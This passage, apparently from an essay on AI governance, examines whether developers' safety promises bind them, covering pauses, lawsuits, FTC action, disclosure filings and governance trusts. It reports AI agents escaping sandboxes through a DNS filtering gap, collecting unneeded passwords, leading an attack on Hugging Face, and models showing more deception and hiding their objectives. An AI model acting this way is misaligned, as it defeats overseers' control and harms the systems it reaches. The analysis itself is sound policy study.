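A developer could rerun the test on a sealed network, with tasks that agents can solve and a clear way to give up on any they can't. If agents stopped breaking out, the impossible tasks probably caused most of the problem. If they still collected passwords they didn't need, the worry about power-seeking would be much stronger. OpenAI has shut away the model that led the attack, so the rerun would need a different one.

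At the end of August 2026, Cotra expected that the leading AI agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. A company could test this by planting a group of agents in a copy of its own network and measuring how long its security staff took to remove them. Researchers could also train a secret loyalty into a model and ask outside auditors to find it. If the auditors usually failed, armies should not buy a model just because it passed an audit.

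Evidence about gradual disempowerment will take longer to emerge. If labour's share of American income fell from 60% to 45% and stayed there, the economic part of the theory would look right. The political part would need separate evidence, such as governments no longer changing their policies when voters turned against them.

War games could measure how far better planning makes up for weaker forces, without the danger of letting a superintelligence try to defeat a state. Chess players measure a program's strength in a similar way, by removing some of its pieces. If officers with AI advice could beat equally skilled officers without it only when the forces were nearly equal, Grace's list of what else power requires would look about right. If they still won with a third as many troops, and could overcome a larger disadvantage with each new model, governments would have reason to worry well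 before any system met the DeepMind definition.

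## Do declarations and promises bind developers?

If superintelligence would bring power over people, it matters whether anyone can hold its builders to what they have said about it. A promise to the whole world is rarely a contract, because nobody gives anything in return for it. In 1892, however, the Court of Appeal in London ordered the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company to pay £100 to Louisa Carlill. The company had advertised that reward to anyone who used its product as directed and still caught flu, and had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. Carlill won because the advertisement specified exactly what she had to do and what she would get, which promises about superintelligence seldom do.

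### Promises and what became of them

| Date | Developer | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI | To "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that was close to building AGI | OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | To experiment with ways for the world's people to "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults" for AI | It ran experiments but kept the decisions |
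| July 2023 | OpenAI | To spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on aligning superintelligence, over four years | It disbanded the team within a year |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | To pause training if its models outran its safety measures | It replaced this with a weaker promise in February 2026 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Not to release a model whose risk stayed high after safeguards | In April 2025 it allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a risky model first |

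The first promise, from OpenAI's charter, applies only if a safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. If developers are taken at their word, Anthropic might seem to have met that trigger already, since it describes itself as safety-conscious and its Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. But OpenAI judges both who is ahead and who is careful enough, so the promise requires nothing of it as long as it thinks it is ahead.

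The pledge of computing power was much more specific. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team that was to receive it, and both left OpenAI in May 2024. Fortune reported that month that the team had never come close to getting its share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike wrote that his team had struggled for computing power and that OpenAI had come to prioritize products over safety.

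This pledge should have become easier to keep every year as OpenAI added computing power, because it covered only a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled annually, that amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later. OpenAI has continued alignment research in other teams, and the four years don't end until July 2027, so it could in theory still meet the target. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its computing power.

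OpenAI kept its literal promise about democratic input, which was to experiment. It paid for ten trial projects in 2023, and in 2025 it asked about a thousand people in various countries how its models should behave, then changed some of its rules in response. It did not hand over any decisions. By October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was using "democratic governance" to mean rules made by governments, such as transparency requirements and tests before release. That is a reasonable use of the phrase, but it changes who gets a say. In 2023, the idea was that someone in Kenya would help decide, whereas now that person depends mostly on the US Congress.

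Anthropic's change was the largest. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors did. When it dropped that commitment, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while rivals raced ahead. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular risk reports and to consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the danger serious.

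Both companies have therefore made their promises depend partly on what rivals do. This is sensible if they are in an assurance game, where each would slow down if the other did. It also means that the least careful developer can release everyone else from their promises. Neither company hid its change, which is more honest than quietly breaking a promise. But some people had already relied on the old promises, including engineers who, by Amodei's account, choose Anthropic because of its safety practices.

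### Steps that cost something

The record since August 2026 is better, because OpenAI slowed down when it thought it might have reached a threshold it had set in advance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model on 7 August because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it adopted in December 2023. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that by 18 August the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra as the reasons.

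OpenAI's security improvements were not enough, and it paused training again in September (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be looking up information got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It did so through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, a great improvement on July, when agents had been outside their restrictions for days.

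Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one, although the old run had already penalised this kind of escape. ChatGPT and the developer interface kept working, so the pause didn't cut off the company's income. Constantin quotes OpenAI's later statement that it had paused "at a real competitive cost", but an outsider can't easily estimate that cost because a company can move idle chips to other work.

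OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had shown more deception than its predecessor and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers probably waited only about a month longer for a new model.

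Anthropic has taken similar steps. Amodei has disclosed that it delayed a training run, and 北京商报 reports that it also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research is less disruptive, but it applies before anything has gone wrong, while most of the other steps came after an incident. In every case, the company decided for itself when to stop and restart.

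### Warnings as evidence

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and putting the public at risk, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. The suit uses OpenAI's own statements in two ways.

OpenAI's public statements can be used to show that it knew the danger. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Courts often exclude out-of-court statements, but a party's own statements are a standard exception, so courts can admit a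 developer's blog posts and interviews as evidence.

What a company knew can matter a lot in a Californian nuisance case. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. OpenAI could reply that a general warning about cyberattacks doesn't show it foresaw this one. California's more specific allegations would be harder to answer. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and did not follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

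The other use is to show deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, and California says these assurances were misleading. A court can judge this claim by comparing what OpenAI said about its sandboxes with how it ran them, without predicting anything about superintelligence. The state's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of a million people who were misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, though a judge could count violations differently or impose much less.

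Neither claim depends on OpenAI's declared aim of building superintelligence. California mentions the pursuit of recursive self-improvement, but as a reason to insist on safeguards, and it also describes AI's possible benefits. A developer that had never mentioned superintelligence could face the same suit if it had run the same tests and given the same assurances.

Four non-profits went further a few days earlier by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies with "Super Intelligence" in their names. The consumer group Public Citizen joined Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), as did the Alliance for Secure AI, which had asked for something more measured than the Sanders-Casar bill. Much of the introduction quotes the defendants, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things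 go "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". The plaintiffs agree with the defendants about the danger and conclude that the companies "must be stopped".

This suit will probably be harder to win than California's. Musk made his remark in 2014, before he had an AI company, so he was criticizing other people's work rather than admitting something about his own. Amodei's estimate concerns the future of AI in general. To win an order against each company, the plaintiffs would have to connect such remarks to something unlawful that the company is doing now. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general doesn't have to do. No court has yet ruled on either suit.

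### What investors have to know

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose known risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over an important falsehood or omission in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Before Anthropic filed its statement, the news site The State of AI pointed out that talking about extinction had so far done the company little harm and had even helped distinguish its product. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just written that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would handle it.

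Anthropic's S-1, filed on 26 October, has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure their alignment. All the world's insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophe (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

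Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's official purpose as developing and maintaining "advanced AI" responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, not as building superintelligence. The business plan is closer to a declaration of that aim. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the plan is recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A month later, Amodei asked Congress for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if the limits apply to every developer, and Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

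Disclosure binds a company less than it seems to, because the company must tell investors about the risk but doesn't have to reduce it. An investor who has read the warning will also find it hard to complain later of not being told. Everyone else can still cite the disclosure against the company. The non-profits were already quoting the sentence about insurers in the week Anthropic repeated it in an amended filing.

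### When a broken promise is deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled charges that it had promised users disappearing messages when recipients had several easy ways to save them. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

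In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News, the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic thought the inquiry might force it to change how it designs its models.

The Snapchat precedent applies well to a promise to customers that a model runs in a secure environment. It applies poorly to the 20% pledge, since few people chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI divided its computing power, and worse still to the charter clause, because nobody can show that OpenAI has broken it. The FTC is therefore most useful against false statements about current products and much less useful against a company that abandons a plan for superintelligence.

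California's SB 53 partly fills that gap. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

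### Who can overrule whom

Since promises are easy to change, both companies have tried to give some decisions to people who don't profit from them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty mostly protects directors who want to give up some profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, which excludes members of the public whom the company endangers.

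Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to do more. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are insulated from any financial interest in Anthropic, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls the Trust the company's main innovation. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect a majority of the board, and the board could in principle dismiss a chief executive who was ignoring a danger.

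The Trust did not always use this power. One of its four seats on the seven-member board fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). This left the Trust's appointees with three of six votes, and the chief executive breaks ties, so for over four months they could not have outvoted the people they were supposed to check.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. loops found no such power in the company's pre-offering charter and guessed that it must be in the Trust's own agreement, which was still secret. Under the filing, a single share held by the seven founders' company will carry 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything except the Trust's seats, while employees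 will get shares that vote only on certain limited matters. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Public shareholders will have little voting power, so an impatient investor can't force Anthropic to hurry. This helps protect a safety promise as long as the founders want to keep it. The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, and the Trust then becomes much more important. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the Trust's four current trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they would govern a company well but doesn't regard them as an AI safety body, and their careers support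 his view.

OpenAI has already tested a structure of this kind. In November 2023 the board of its non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The board had the legal power to fire him, but it couldn't run the company without the people who built the models. Anthropic's Trust would face the same difficulty if it opposed the founders, because most employees would probably side with them.

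OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the reorganisation removed the cap on investors' profits. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It also promised them that a safety committee could stop a release, and that directors would put the mission before shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions. These are some of the firmest promises any developer has made, because OpenAI made them to officials who can go to court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is now suing both the company and the Foundation.

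### Whether this teaches companies to keep quiet

If California wins partly because OpenAI spent a decade warning about cyberattacks, every developer's lawyers will advise its executives to stop giving warnings. That would be a loss, because outsiders can't examine unreleased models, and much of what lawmakers know about the danger comes from people who work on them.

Anthropic's filing partly supports this objection. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own estimate above 10% within the decade. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. But the filing includes the warning because the law requires companies to disclose risks, so legal duties have softened the company's language while also keeping it from leaving the risk out.

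Staying silent about dangers is also risky for developers. American cigarette makers denied for decades what they knew from their own research, and in 1998 the largest of them agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion over 25 years. Their internal documents were far more damaging than a public warning would have been. Silence also wouldn't help a developer if its duty were based on what a competent developer ought to foresee.

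Lawmakers could protect candour more directly. Californian courts already refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage repairs. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and the reports help to prevent crashes. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that promptly reported an AI's escape from its sandbox, while leaving the developer fully liable for having claimed that the sandbox was secure. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its incidents with public blog posts and redacted messages. This suggests such a rule might be useful, because companies respond this way when they expect an opponent to use whatever they hand over.

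The objection is stronger for promises. A developer that fears being sued over its safety framework can promise less, and SB 53 lets it choose most of what the framework contains. Protecting people who report accidents would not prevent that. Legislators would have to set the minimum promises themselves, as Amodei now says he wants Congress to do.
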